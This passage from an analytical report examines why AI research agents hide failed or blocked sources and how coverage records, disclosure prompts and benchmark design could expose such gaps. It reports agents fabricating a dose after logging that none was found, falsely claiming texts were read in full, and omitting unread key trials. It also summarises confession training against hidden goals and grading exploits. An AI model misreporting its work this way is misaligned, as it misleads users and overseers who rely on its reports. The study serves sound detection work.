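Agents sometimes write down that they lack the information and then answer anyway, so failure to notice can't explain every unreported gap. Guo and colleagues found logs with lines such as "Dose found: None", after which the agent gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The agent with the untrained neural network had also identified its problem.

In such cases, the agent may have had nowhere to admit the failure. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers removed this requirement for three models, the share of runs that hid the failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5, and from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2. Research reports have fixed formats too, and a template with headings for healing, handling and guidelines has no obvious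 place to mention a trial the agent couldn't open.

The instructions that come with agent software don't help much. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* examined the prompts of nine widely used frameworks for building agents, and none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. With the prompt from CrewAI, one of the nine, 24.7% of responses were dishonest.

The same study compared changes to the prompt. With the original instructions, 14.1% of responses were dishonest. Adding an instruction to check that the tool had returned the requested information reduced this to 6.5%. Requiring the model to begin with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" reduced it to 0.9%. The study concludes that the model mainly lacked a named state in which it was allowed not to answer. That is plausible, but the OK/FAILED instruction also listed what counts as a failure, including empty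 results and redacted placeholders, so it may have helped the model notice failures as well as report them.

The third explanation is that training rewards reports that look complete. Models learn partly from graders that score their outputs. According to VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI*, many forms of deception arise in this phase, when models earn rewards for a mix of correctness, style and safety. Guo and colleagues also suggest that training puts more weight on sounding helpful and complete than on sticking to what the sources support. A grader comparing two reports on Velan could easily give a higher score to the one with a confident recommendation than to the one stating that the agent had not read the largest trial, particularly because LLM judges are poor at detecting omissions.

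This account fits the observations but has the weakest direct support, because neither source reports an experiment testing how changes in training affect disclosure. Guo and colleagues found that even with explicit instructions to avoid guessing and report problems, agents hid the failure in 25% to 50% of runs, depending on the model. A trained habit could explain these remaining cases, but it's also possible that the agents still hadn't noticed the failure.

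On present evidence, most omissions after a quiet failure probably happen because the agent didn't notice the failure. When it did notice, the lack of a place to report the failure seems to matter a good deal. Training may underlie both, since a model that learned to treat every task as having an answer is less likely to look for failures.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test each explanation by changing one thing at a time:

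| Explanation | Change to make | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did not notice | Label each incomplete page "not read in full" | The agent discloses more gaps with the same report template |
| It had no place to report the gap | Add a required field for unread sources | It discloses more of the gaps that it had already noted in the log |
| Training taught it to look complete | Train two copies of a model with graders that differ only in how they score an admitted gap | The copies disclose different amounts when they work from the same notes |

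Replaying a run can show where an agent left out a gap. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) replays runs to study why agents see telling evidence but fail to act on it. The researchers took 43 records of real investigations and cut each one just before the agent committed to a diagnosis. They then showed seven models sometimes a single experiment and sometimes the whole log, to find where the models stopped using the evidence properly.

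An operator could do the same with unread sources. In the Velan run, the operator would copy the agent's state right after the failed visit, again after older messages are compressed, and again just before the agent writes the report. The operator would then ask each copy which sources it had not read. If the first copy names the 2025 trial and the second doesn't, the information was lost in compression. If the last copy names the trial but the report leaves it out, the agent knew about the gap and didn't disclose it. The operator should question only the copies, because asking the working agent would remind it of the gap.

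This requires a fuller log than many systems keep. Pagadala and colleagues recommend recording the queries, the ranked results, the pages opened, the exact passages that reached the model, the reason the run ended, and the final answer. Without the exact passages, nobody can tell whether the writing model received the note about the trial.

### When an omission is deception

Guo and colleagues define deception by comparing the report with the log. Let *g* be the user's goal, *R* the final report and *τ* the full record of what the agent did. A function Φ gives 1 if the task looks successful and 0 if it looks like a failure. Deception occurs when

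Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*)

that is, when the task looks successful from the report but the record shows that it failed. If the hospital asked for a review of the main evidence on Velan, the report would score 1, because it reads like such a review. The record would score 0, because the agent never opened the largest trial. The omission would therefore count as deception.

A tester can apply this definition without guessing at the agent's motives, but it is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word. It would include an agent that believed an abstract was the full article and reported on it in good faith, which most people would call a mistake. It also treats success as all or nothing, though a report can be accurate about healing time and misleading about safety.

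Under a narrower test, an omission would be deceptive if the record shows that the agent recognised the gap, the gap could affect the conclusion, and the report leads the reader to believe there was none. The agent that claimed to have coded truncated texts "in full" probably meets this test, although it may have overlooked the notice. Falsely claiming to have verified every source is a clearer case than staying silent, because it gives the reader an explicit assurance. But silence can mislead just as badly if the user had asked specifically about the 2025 trial.

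The narrower test works less well when several agents share the work. If the summariser dropped the failed visit, the writer reported honestly on everything it received. No single agent deceived anyone, but the hospital still got a misleading report. Training the writer to be more honest would not fix this, so it makes more sense to hold the people who built or run the system responsible for the gap than to look for a dishonest model.

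### What an agent should disclose

Guo and colleagues say there is too little research on what an agent must tell its user, but the tests above imply some minimum requirements. An agent should report that it could not obtain a source, give the true reason, and name anything it used instead. An honest Velan report would state that the agent found a 2025 trial with 4,000 patients but could not read it because the link led to a login page. Writing "no trial has examined infections" would be inventing a finding, and "the agent is not permitted to read medical trials" would be a false excuse.

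A caveat also has to affect the conclusion. If that sentence appears under limitations while the summary still recommends Velan without qualification, the report repeats the fault of the study with the untrained neural network. A manager who reads only the summary would get the recommendation without the reason to doubt it.

Software can check a short, fixed form of disclosure more easily than free text. When models in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* marked a retrieval "FAILED", the rest of the response was honest in more than 99% of cases. When they left out the required line, they gave an unsupported value nearly half the time. An operator can therefore treat a missing status line as a warning. Relying on unprompted caveats would have caught almost nothing, since only one of 5,111 responses gave a value together with a warning that it might be unreliable.

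### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early, proof-of-concept method for training a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking this way, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*. The model first gives its normal answer, then produces a second output, the confession.

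The answer is scored as usual, and the confession is rewarded separately, only for honesty. Willison (2026) quotes four of the OpenAI researchers, who compare this to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its original bad behaviour. If admitting a fault lowered the answer's score, training would encourage the model to hide it.

OpenAI also argues that honest confessions are easier to train than honest answers, because a grader can verify one admitted fault more easily than it can search an answer for every possible fault. The researchers tested the method on invented facts, ignored instructions, hidden goals and exploited grading loopholes. Honest reporting improved in all four areas, and the models often confessed to behaviour they had concealed in their answers.

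For research agents, this would help most with gaps the agent has recognised. A model that wrote about the 2025 trial from its abstract alone, and recognised this, could admit it in the confession even if the report presented the trial as fully read. The hospital would see the admission only if the operator displayed the confession or incorporated it into the report.

A confession can't reveal a gap that the model did not notice. OpenAI found that models failed to confess more often when they had broken an instruction out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. An agent that mistakes a preview for the whole article is confused in this way, so it could honestly report no gaps, and the reader might take this as evidence that it had read everything. The same problem would arise if an earlier summary left out a failed visit, because the model writing the report would have no record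 of the failure to confess.

A confession that reports no faults is also hard to verify, because a grader would have to search the whole run for a fault the model didn't mention. For unread sources, though, ordinary code can do much of that search. The fetch tool can record every refused, incomplete or unopened page as it happens, and the software can compare that record with the confession and the report.

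## Recording every source and writing a coverage statement

A coverage record is a table with one row for every source the agent identifies, including those it cannot open. The software keeps this table separate from the model's messages and notes, so a failed visit stays in the table even if a later summary omits it. At the end of the run, the agent uses the table to write the coverage statement, a short passage in the report on which sources it read, which it did not, and what difference the unread ones could make.

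### Listing sources before reading them

The agent should start the record before it opens any sources. The first rows hold the sources the user named and those that any report on the subject would need, such as the current national guideline. After each search, the agent adds the relevant results, and as it reads, it adds any relevant source mentioned that isn't listed yet. If the agent drew up the list from its notes at the end, it would mostly list the sources it had been able to open.

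Human reviewers have made a similar mistake. The 2009 version of the PRISMA flow diagram, which shows how many records a systematic review found and kept, had a box for records from places other than databases. According to *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S*, many researchers counted only the records that met their criteria in that box, so readers couldn't tell how many others they had looked at. The 2020 version states explicitly that researchers should count every record they retrieved.

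The agent should also mark key sources at this stage, before it knows which ones it can open. Otherwise it could reach a login page, decide that the trial behind it probably didn't matter, and move on. If it changes its judgement later, the record should keep both judgements and the reason for the change.

Each row starts as "not opened" and should end the run with one of these statuses:

| Status | When it applies |
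|---|---|
| Read in full | The complete text reached the model |
| Read in part | Some of the main text reached the model |
| Abstract only | The model received the abstract but none of the main text |
| Blocked | An access barrier left the agent with no more than a title or a search snippet |
| Not found | The agent knows of the source, perhaps from a reference list, but could not locate it |
| Excluded, with a reason | The agent judged the source irrelevant or unsuitable because of its content |

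A row still marked "not opened" at the end counts as unread.

The agent should not mark a blocked source as excluded, because it has too little information about the content to reject it. *Live viral measles-mumps-rubella revaccination and varicella vaccination in children and adolescents* (2026), a systematic review of vaccines for young people with arthritis, records six reports as "not retrieved" and leaves them out of its count of exclusions. The reviewers tried their institutions, publishers' websites and libraries but could not obtain these reports, so they could not confirm whether the reports were eligible.

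### Letting code fill in the status

A script should set each source's status from the tool logs wherever it can, because the model may not notice that a page was incomplete. One of Fei and colleagues' agents claimed to have coded a truncated historical text "in full", but a script would have recorded the text as "read in part".

Simple rules can set each row's status. A login or payment error sets the row to "blocked". If the page checks find only 310 words of an article that should have about 7,000, the software sets the row to "abstract only". A row becomes "read in full" only if the text passes every check and the software then gives all of it to the model. If the model's notes conflict with the log, the log takes precedence, and the software flags the conflict for a person to review.

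The log can't show how well the model used the text, so "read in full" means only that the model had access to all of it.

Code should do the counting too. A few lines would have caught the errors in *A systematic review of the hybrid machine learning models* (2025), a review of software that detects brain tumours. The reviewers started with 979 records and removed 402, which leaves 577, but they report screening 628. They sought 72 reports and could not retrieve 54, which leaves 18, but they report assessing 49. They then excluded all 49 and included 31 studies. A reader can't work out from these figures how much of the literature the reviewers read.

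### What the record should contain

Among the works discussed here, only *Your Research Agent Needs a Degraded-Source Flag*, from the marketing site marketmai, lists fields for recording an agent's source failures. It recommends recording the source, the command or address used, the time, the error, the number of retries, the effect on the report and the change in confidence. It gives no test results, but the fields are sensible. The table adds others that a research report needs, using the blocked 2025 trial of Velan as the example.

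| Field | Entry for the 2025 trial | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Title, authors, year, permanent identifier | Record-keeping agent |
| How the agent found it | Third query, fourth result | Code |
| Why it is relevant | Largest trial, may report infections | Research agent |
| Key source? | Yes | Research agent, before opening it |
| Status | Blocked | Code |
| Reason | Login page | Code |
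| Text received | None of about 7,000 words | Code |
| Attempts | Publisher's site, search for an open copy, request to the user, each with a time | Code |
| Substitute used | None | Writing agent |
| Effect on the report | No recommendation to switch | Writing agent |

The reason a source could not be read needs its own field because anyone trying to fix the gap has to know whether to log in, pay or look for a working link. *Medical waste management within the Green Hospital approach* (2026), another systematic review, reports a high number of unretrieved reports, but the reviewers' log did not sort them by reason. A reader therefore can't tell how many a better library could have supplied.

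"Effect on the report" is more useful than a general confidence rating because it shows which claims a missing source affects. In a report on Velan, the blocked trial affects the claims about safety but hardly affects those about healing time, and a rating of "medium confidence" for the whole report would not show that difference.

*PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen and Page) distinguishes a study from the reports about it. A trial with results at three months and again at two years is one study with two reports. An agent should give each report its own row and link the rows, because the early report does not contain the later results. A preprint and the journal version of the same report can share a row, as long as the record shows which of them the agent read.

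### Recording the searches

The record needs a second table for searches. Each row should give the database, the exact query, any filters, the date, the number of results and the number the agent looked at. These details let someone find the mistake later if a database ignored a misnamed filter.

The software must distinguish an empty search from a failed one. marketmai gives the example of a search on X that returned "Unauthorized" after one retry. Reporting that the agent found no relevant posts would present a login problem as a finding about what people were discussing. Similarly, "no registered trials of Velan in children" is a finding only if the search of the trial register succeeded.

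The agent should record the number of results it could see. Google and Google Scholar show at most 1,000 records for a search, even when the estimated total is higher, and Rethlefsen and Page advise reviewers never to report more than that. If reviewers decide in advance to look at only the first 200, they should report 200. An agent whose search tool returns five results at a time should record five.

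### Several agents, one record

When several agents share a record, two of them may add the same trial under slightly different titles, or one may overwrite another's entry. Gusev and Bernal Neira avoided this by having one agent process all additions to their agents' shared literature collection, one at a time. The other agents sent it links and their reasons for including each source, then continued their research.

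A coverage record can use the same arrangement with a few permission rules. Research agents propose new rows, and the record-keeping agent adds them and merges duplicates. Only code can change a row's status. The writing agent can read everything but can edit only the fields on substitutes and effects, because its work benefits most from a record that looks complete. No agent can delete a row.

Corrections should leave the old entry in place. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents did this with a different kind of record. They had reported certified results for 269 of 289 benchmark problems, then found that their checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. They withdrew the claim, rechecked everything and kept the old records so that others could audit the change. If a user supplies the 2025 trial halfway through a run, the row should show when the file arrived and that the trial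 was blocked until then. Paragraphs written before the file arrived may need revising.

### The precedent in systematic reviews

*PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* asks systematic reviewers to count the reports they could not retrieve, and says it is also useful to list potentially relevant studies whose full text they could not access. A list is much more helpful than a count because a reader who sees only "3 reports not retrieved" can't tell whether one of them was a trial with 4,000 patients.

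*Vitamin D and subsequent all-age and premature mortality* (2013) followed this practice before PRISMA 2020. Its reviewers had only abstracts for 11 articles and could not obtain two others at all. They wrote to authors for more information, and four sent full texts, which gave the review three more articles to appraise. An additional file lists the articles the reviewers still couldn't read.

*PRISMA-S* (Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues, 2021) lists 16 items for reviewers to report about their searches. They include the name of each database, the full search strategy "copied and pasted exactly as run", any limits with a justification, the date of the last search, the number of records from each source, the method for removing duplicates, and whether the reviewers followed up citations or contacted experts. Rethlefsen and colleagues drew these items from 405 candidates through three rounds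 of expert surveys, a conference and public comment. A poor search can satisfy the checklist, which covers only reporting, but a reader can then see that the search was poor.

An agent can produce most of this automatically because its software already handles every query and result. People have to remember to save each search, which is probably one reason their records are so patchy.

### What guidance on AI adds

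In October 2025, Cochrane and three other organisations that publish evidence reviews jointly issued *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025). Reviewers remain responsible for the review under this statement and must disclose any AI that makes or suggests judgements. They should report the tool, its version and the date, what they used it for, why its use was justified, any interests they have in it, and its limitations, including the potential impact of each.

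The position statement has no separate item for sources that the AI could not read. An access barrier fits under the limitations item, and the requirement to discuss its impact is the part most relevant to an agent's report. But a reviewer could satisfy that item with a general remark about AI errors and never mention a blocked trial. The statement is based on a set of recommendations called RAISE, whose third version became available in March 2026, according to UBC Wiki.

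In *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews* (2025), Holst, Moenck and colleagues propose a more detailed checklist called PRISMA-trAIce, with a flow diagram that separates exclusions by AI from exclusions by people. This separation is worth copying because a reader may want to check the AI's exclusions first. Despite its name, PRISMA-trAIce isn't an official PRISMA checklist. In August 2026, members of the group that oversees PRISMA declined to endorse it because its development had not followed their process. Moher, Page and colleagues wrote in *PRISMA-trAIce* (2026) that official guidance on AI tools would come soon.

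### How well human reviewers comply

A reporting standard does not ensure that people follow it. *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist* (Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues, 2024) examined 67 reviews of medical treatments that used PRISMA 2020. None met every item, and on average they met 43% of the items. Only eight reported their search strategy properly, and only seven properly described the studies they had excluded.

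Under the study's strict scoring, a review got credit for an item only if it reported every essential element. The sample also left out Cochrane reviews, which tend to be more complete. *Compliance of systematic reviews and meta-analyses in ophthalmology with the PRISMA statement* (2026), which used AI to grade 207 reviews, credited 96% of them with full search strategies. The two studies cover different fields and years, but the gap between 12% and 96% on nearly the same item suggests that the result depends heavily on how the grader scores it.

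Other findings support a fairly low estimate. Rethlefsen and colleagues cite research that found reproducible searches in only 64% of reviews with a librarian co-author. In *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review* (2025), a study of emergency-medicine journals, no review met every item. Reviews that used PRISMA 2020 did significantly better than the others on only one item, the one on bias from missing results.

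An operator therefore shouldn't expect much from asking an agent to follow a checklist. The software can require the record instead, and block a report if a row has no status, the counts don't add up, or the coverage statement omits a key source the agent didn't read.

### A prompt that asks for a missing-source report

In September 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira published the prompts they gave their agents. One prompt tells the agents to include clearly relevant works even when no lawful full text is available. For each of these works, they give the bibliographic details, explain its relevance, and "record that the source remains unretrieved and unread". They also list it in a missing-source report so that the user can supply a copy later, but they don't stop work to ask for one.

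The prompt addresses several causes of silent omission. It gives agents a named status for an unread source and a place to report it. Agents also explain why the source is relevant, which helps the user decide which papers are worth obtaining. They can keep working without the source, so they have less reason to leave it out of the report. An earlier prompt in the same project had no such instruction and only pointed the agents to "openly accessible literature".

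Gusev and Bernal Neira did not measure the prompt's effect, so the list of missing papers it produced may have been complete or only partial. They present the prompt as an example of how they worked, and describe the additions to the later prompt as housekeeping. The prompt relies on the agents to recognise that they haven't read something, so it would probably miss an article that a tool had cut short without warning.

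The missing-source report goes to the person running the agents, who may not pass it on to readers. A separate prompt, for turning notes into papers, suggests qualifying claims of novelty with phrases such as "To the best of our knowledge". That phrase doesn't show which papers the agents failed to read. An operator who borrows the method should therefore have the agent put the unread key sources in the report itself. A combined instruction could be:

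A research agent should add every relevant source to the coverage record before opening it, and mark it as key if it could change the conclusion. The agent should not remove a source because it cannot read it. In the report, the agent should name each key source it did not read in full, give the reason, and state which claims that source could change. If an unread key source could overturn a claim, the agent should say so in the same sentence as the claim.

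This wording is untested too. An operator can try it on a few questions with known blocked sources before relying on it.

### A record with 20 sources

Suppose the hospital widens its question from surgical wounds to wounds of every kind. The agent now identifies 20 relevant sources, and five of them are key. (These sources are also invented.)

| Status | Sources | Of which key |
|---|---|---|
| Read in full | 12 | 2 |
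| Read in part | 1 | 0 |
| Abstract only | 3 | 0 |
| Blocked | 3 | 3 |
| Not found | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 5 |

Full-text coverage is 12/20, or 60%. Key-source coverage is 2/5, or 40%.

The agent read two of the five key sources, the 2023 national surgical guideline and a trial of healing time in leg ulcers. It was blocked from reading the 2025 trial in surgical patients, a registry study of burns and a trial in patients with foot ulcers. Those three are the only large studies that measured infections.

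Small changes in how sources are counted can make the same run look much better. If the agent counts abstracts and partial texts as read, coverage rises to 16/20, or 80%. If it marks the three blocked sources as excluded and drops them from the total, full-text coverage becomes 12/17, or 71%, and key-source coverage becomes 2/2, or 100%. The report should therefore give the number of sources with each status along with the percentages.

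### A poor statement and a good one

A poor coverage statement for this run might read:

> This report is based on a comprehensive review of 20 sources, some of which may not have been fully accessible. Readers should consult a qualified professional before making decisions.

The agent read only 12 of the 20 in full, so the first sentence is misleading. "May not have been" presents a known failure as a possibility. A manager could not tell from this passage that anything about infections was missing, so they would not know which papers to ask a librarian for.

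A good statement takes its facts from the record:

> On 3 December 2026, the agent searched two medical databases and a trial register, and checked the references in the 2023 national guideline. It identified 20 relevant sources. It read 12 in full, one in part and only the abstracts of three. It could not open three others and could not find one. Five of the 20 sources could change the recommendation, and the agent read two of them. It could not read the other three, which are the largest studies of infection: a 2025 trial in surgical patients (login required), a 2024 registry study of burns (payment required) and a 2026 trial in foot ulcers (site blocks bots). If they show more infections under Velan, the hospital should keep using gauze. A medical library may be able to supply them. The searches may have missed other relevant sources. The appendix lists every search and every source.

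A reader can act on this version because it names the missing papers, gives the reason for each, and connects them to a decision. According to an AI-written summary in the journal app JClub, Spitale and Germani (2026) similarly argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that AI summary tools should report how much information they removed and whether a reader can recover it.

The sentence about keeping gauze shows the stakes simply. A report with numerical findings can also give bounds on its conclusion.

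### Why the first claim must change too

Suppose the report opens with this claim:

> Velan heals wounds faster than gauze and is safe for routine use, so the hospital should switch.

Adding a good coverage statement at the end would not fix this. The agent might have called Velan safe because the small trials reported few infections. But if 2% of wounds become infected under gauze, a trial with 60 patients in each group would average about one infection in the gauze group, and only about one more in the Velan group if Velan doubled the risk. The small trials can't rule out a serious problem, and the agent hasn't read the studies that could.

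The opening should change to something like this:

> Wounds healed sooner under Velan in the trials the agent read, but the hospital should not switch yet. The agent could not read the three largest studies of infection.

The agent can keep the claim about healing because it read the evidence for it, but it has to remove the claim about safety, along with the recommendation.

In published reviews by people, too, the opening can easily omit a gap that is disclosed later. Ibrahim and Zaghamir (2026), in *Palliative and end-of-life nursing care in Saudi Arabia*, looked for 114 reports and could not retrieve 100 of them. All 14 that they obtained met their criteria, so many of the missing 100 would probably have qualified too. They give the number of missing reports in the description of the flow diagram. But in the abstract they report only that 14 studies met the criteria, and in the conclusion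 they recommend national changes to training and services without mentioning the missing reports.

Elsheikh, Bograin and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Polycystic Ovary Syndrome and Markers of Subclinical Atherosclerosis*, handled a similar gap much better. They could not retrieve 32 of 50 reports. They warn that the missing reports might have had different findings, and they cite the gap as one reason for rating the certainty of the evidence low or very low. They also mention a reviewer's concern, which suggests that a peer reviewer had raised the issue. They included nine of the 18 reports they read, and at that rate the missing 32 would contain about 16 more eligible studies. Yet in the abstract they attribute the limits of the findings only to "heterogeneity and observational designs", so someone who reads only the abstract would not learn about the missing reports.

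The software can also hold back a report if its summary makes a claim that depends on an unread key source without mentioning the gap. Deciding which claims depend on that source takes judgement, so a person should check those links when the decision matters.

### Objections

Critics could argue that coverage statements will become boilerplate, and limitations sections give them good reason. Ibrahim and Zaghamir spend a full paragraph of theirs on varied study designs, publication bias, language bias and the lack of a registered protocol, but never mention the 100 reports there. An agent trained on thousands of such paragraphs can easily write a similar one.

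The best defence is to have code generate the factual part of the coverage statement from the record and leave the model to explain how the gaps affect the conclusion. An operator can also check whether the statement would fit a report on another subject. If it would, it is too vague. Gusev and Bernal Neira apply a similar standard to disclosures about AI. They want a record of what someone checked, how they checked it and what they found, because a bare statement that "AI was used" gives a reader none of this.

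Length is a smaller problem. The good statement above has about 145 words, and the full table can go in an appendix or a separate file. When the agent has read every key source, two sentences are enough. The report needs to give the most space to gaps that could change a decision, which should also keep a serious gap from getting lost in a long list of trivial ones. marketmai recommends putting failed sources near the top, before any recommendations. That makes sense for a key source, but a dead link to a third small trial can go later in the report.

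The most serious objection is that a coverage statement can give false assurance when the list of sources is incomplete. The 60% in the example is a share of the 20 sources the agent identified. If another ten relevant sources exist, the agent has read 12 of 30, or 40%, and the record would not show this. This is a realistic worry, since Elicit missed 51 studies that were open and in its own index. A precise percentage may make a reader more confident than the statement "some sources were missing" would.

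Targets could make this worse. An agent that has to reach 80% coverage could meet the target by searching less, because every source it finds but can't open lowers the figure. In the 20-source example, leaving the three blocked sources and the one it could not find off the list would raise full-text coverage from 60% to 75%. An operator should therefore not reward an agent for a high percentage calculated from its own list.

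Even so, dropping the coverage statement would give the reader less information without making the list of sources any more complete. The report should describe the figure as a share of the sources identified, never of "the literature", and explain how the agent searched. A librarian who sees that the agent searched two databases and a trial register can point out that it missed the database that covers nursing journals.

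## Why checks on format and citations pass incomplete reports

Suppose the hospital's agent expands its three sentences on Velan into a four-page report, still without the 2025 trial, and software checks it before the manager reads it. The report can pass all six of the usual checks:

| Check | What it compares | Why the missing trial makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Required headings | The report's headings with a template | The agent can fill every heading from the sources it opened |
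| Length | The word count with a minimum | Text about the two small trials counts as much as any other |
| Number of citations | The count with a minimum | Citing a third small trial adds as much as citing the largest one |
| Working links | Each cited address with the server's reply | The report has no link to the trial |
| Citation accuracy | Each cited claim with the page it cites | No claim cites the trial |
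| LLM judge's quality score | The report with the question, a list of criteria and sometimes another report | None of these has to mention the trial |

Each check starts from the report, or from a template, question or list of criteria that may have nothing to do with the trial. Raising the pass mark won't help, because all the report's links already work and all its cited claims have support.

Some of the checks can penalise an agent for disclosing a gap. Suppose the agent adds a fourth sentence to the original three, linking to a 4,000-patient trial and saying that a login page prevented it from reading the paper. If the journal's server returns a 401 error to the link checker, the share of working links falls from 3/3 to 3/4. A citation checker that receives only a login form cannot confirm the number of patients, so citation accuracy may also fall to 75%. The software should therefore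 list links to blocked sources separately and leave them out of both scores.

Minimum lengths and citation counts can also let incomplete reports pass. An agent that runs out of readable sources can reach the minimum by writing more about the ones it has, while a short report that admits the gap would fail. Requiring a heading for infections is a little more useful, but a passing remark under that heading would satisfy the check.

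### What these checks do catch

Format and citation checks are easy to run, and they find faults that people often miss. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) used an automated pipeline to check references in the proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences. They found no "mysterious" citations, their term for a kind of suspect reference, in the 2021 papers, but found them in 2–6% of the papers in each of the four 2025 proceedings. Errors in titles and authors' names had also risen sharply. All of these papers had been through peer review.

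Governments have published similar errors. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes a report from the European cybersecurity agency ENISA in which, by one count, 26 of 492 footnotes were incorrect. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy after journalists found problems with at least six of its 67 academic citations. Looking up every reference before publication would probably have caught most of these errors.

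An operator should keep such checks, then, but a pass shows only that the report's references are sound.

### How DeepResearch Bench scores a report

Developers often compare research agents on *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Experienced specialists wrote its 100 tasks, which cover 22 fields and are split evenly between English and Chinese. Its two automatic scoring methods are RACE, which grades the report, and FACT, which grades the report's citations.

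In RACE, an LLM judge (Gemini 2.5 Pro) first decides how much four qualities should count for the task: comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. It then writes detailed criteria for each quality, with weights. Next, it reads the report alongside a reference report on the same task and scores both against every criterion. Software combines these into a weighted total *S* for each report and calculates:

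RACE score = *S*(report) ÷ (*S*(report) + *S*(reference))

A report as good as the reference scores 0.5, which the benchmark presents as 50. Du and colleagues compare two reports because judges tend to give uniformly high marks when they read one report at a time.

The reference reports came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research in April 2025. A high comprehensiveness score therefore means that the judge rated a report's coverage highly compared with that of another agent's report.

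*O-Researcher* (2026) describes this score as how fully a report covers all key aspects of the query. If the hospital asks about healing, handling and infections, a competent judge should lower the score of a report that leaves out infections. But the judge can treat the topic as covered if the report has a paragraph on it based on the two small trials. A judge might remember a famous missing source from its training, but not a trial published after that training.

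The score can also fail to reflect a gap that both reports share. Suppose each report would get a total of 8 with the 2025 trial and 7 without it. If only the reference report uses the trial, the agent's report scores 7 ÷ (7 + 8), or about 0.47. If the login page stopped both agents, it scores 7 ÷ (7 + 7), or 0.5, the same as if both had read the trial. Agents tend to fail on the same paywalls, so this could happen often.

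Du and colleagues report a strong correlation between RACE scores and the scores of human experts, who graded four agents' reports on 50 of the Chinese tasks. This is good evidence that the judge's scores resemble people's, but only weak evidence that the judge can detect an unread source, because the experts graded the same four qualities and a well-written report can mislead them too.

FACT checks citations. An LLM judge extracts each linked statement from the report and merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page. A tool fetches each cited page, and the judge decides whether the page supports the statement. The results are citation accuracy and "effective citations", the average number of supported statements per task. Both measure only what the agent cited. The judge can only answer "support" or "not support", so it could count an accurate citation of a subscription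 article as unsupported if a paywall blocks the fetch tool.

The results show how little citation accuracy reveals about coverage of a topic. These are four of the 16 systems in the 2025 test:

| System | Citation accuracy | Effective citations per task | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 94.0% | 9.8 | 24.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.3 | 40.7 |
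| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4% | 111.2 | 48.5 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0% | 40.8 | 46.9 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest citation accuracy of all 16 and the lowest comprehensiveness, so a reader who judged by citation accuracy alone would have picked the least comprehensive report. A system can do fairly well on both measures, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did (93.7% for citation accuracy and 39.0 for comprehensiveness).

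The number of effective citations can overstate how many sources an agent read, because ten different facts from one page count as ten. A count of 111 effective citations could come from far fewer sources.

Developers still use the benchmark. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) used it in October 2026, and *FS-Researcher* (2026) compared its reports with ones by Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research. A reference report from April 2025 can't contain anything published since, so missing the past year's research doesn't put a new agent at a disadvantage in the comparison.

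### Checklists drawn from the question

Other benchmarks replace general criteria with a checklist for each task. For *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 break each question into points that a report must address, and experts then reviewed the lists. The checklist for a question about the US market for business AI services has nine items, one of which is whether the report gives the market's size for 2024 and 2025.

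Such a list is good at finding parts of the question that the agent ignored. But if the agent took the market size from a press release because the original study was behind a paywall, the report would still pass the item on market size.

The Oppo team that analysed about 1,000 agent reports also built a benchmark with 419 checklist items for 100 tasks. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the English version of the MiroFlow agent passed 72% of the items, the highest share of any system, but its reports averaged only two effective citations each and its citation accuracy was 23%. So an agent can satisfy most of a checklist on structure and content with hardly any verifiable sources. The team argues that scoring only the final report does not adequately reflect how an agent looks for information.

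### Tests in which every page opens

Some developers test agents on a fixed collection of documents instead of the live web, as Pagadala and colleagues do. This makes tests repeatable, because every agent searches the same material and no page changes between runs.

When every document in a test collection opens in full, an agent never reaches a login page. An agent that records each blocked source and tells the reader would then behave the same as one that silently skips them, and the two could get the same score. The developer wouldn't learn about the difference until the agents were working for real users.

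Wang and colleagues test agents on the live web, where they encounter real access barriers. But a website may block an agent one day and allow it the next, so two agents may not face the same test. And a checklist based on the question has no item for sources the agent could not open, so the agent earns no credit for disclosing them.

### Models find additions more easily than deletions

LLM judges did badly when researchers asked them directly whether anything was missing, even though the test material was simpler than research reports.

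In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models poems, number sequences and changes to computer code, each with a copy from which they had removed about a tenth of the lines or numbers. The models had to list what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2% on F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and many scored under 50%. An ordinary program that compares two files would have found every deletion.

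Fu and colleagues then gave three of the models poems and code with lines added. The models scored nearly 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores on deletions were 56.9% lower on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that the models did worse on deletions because a language model works by attending to pieces of text, and a deletion leaves none. In support of this, scores rose by an average of 35.7% when the researchers put a placeholder, such as "missing line", at each gap.

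Those models are now old, and their exact scores matter little. But the same pattern appeared in 2026 in a more realistic task, judging medical notes.

### Fox and colleagues' test of eight judges

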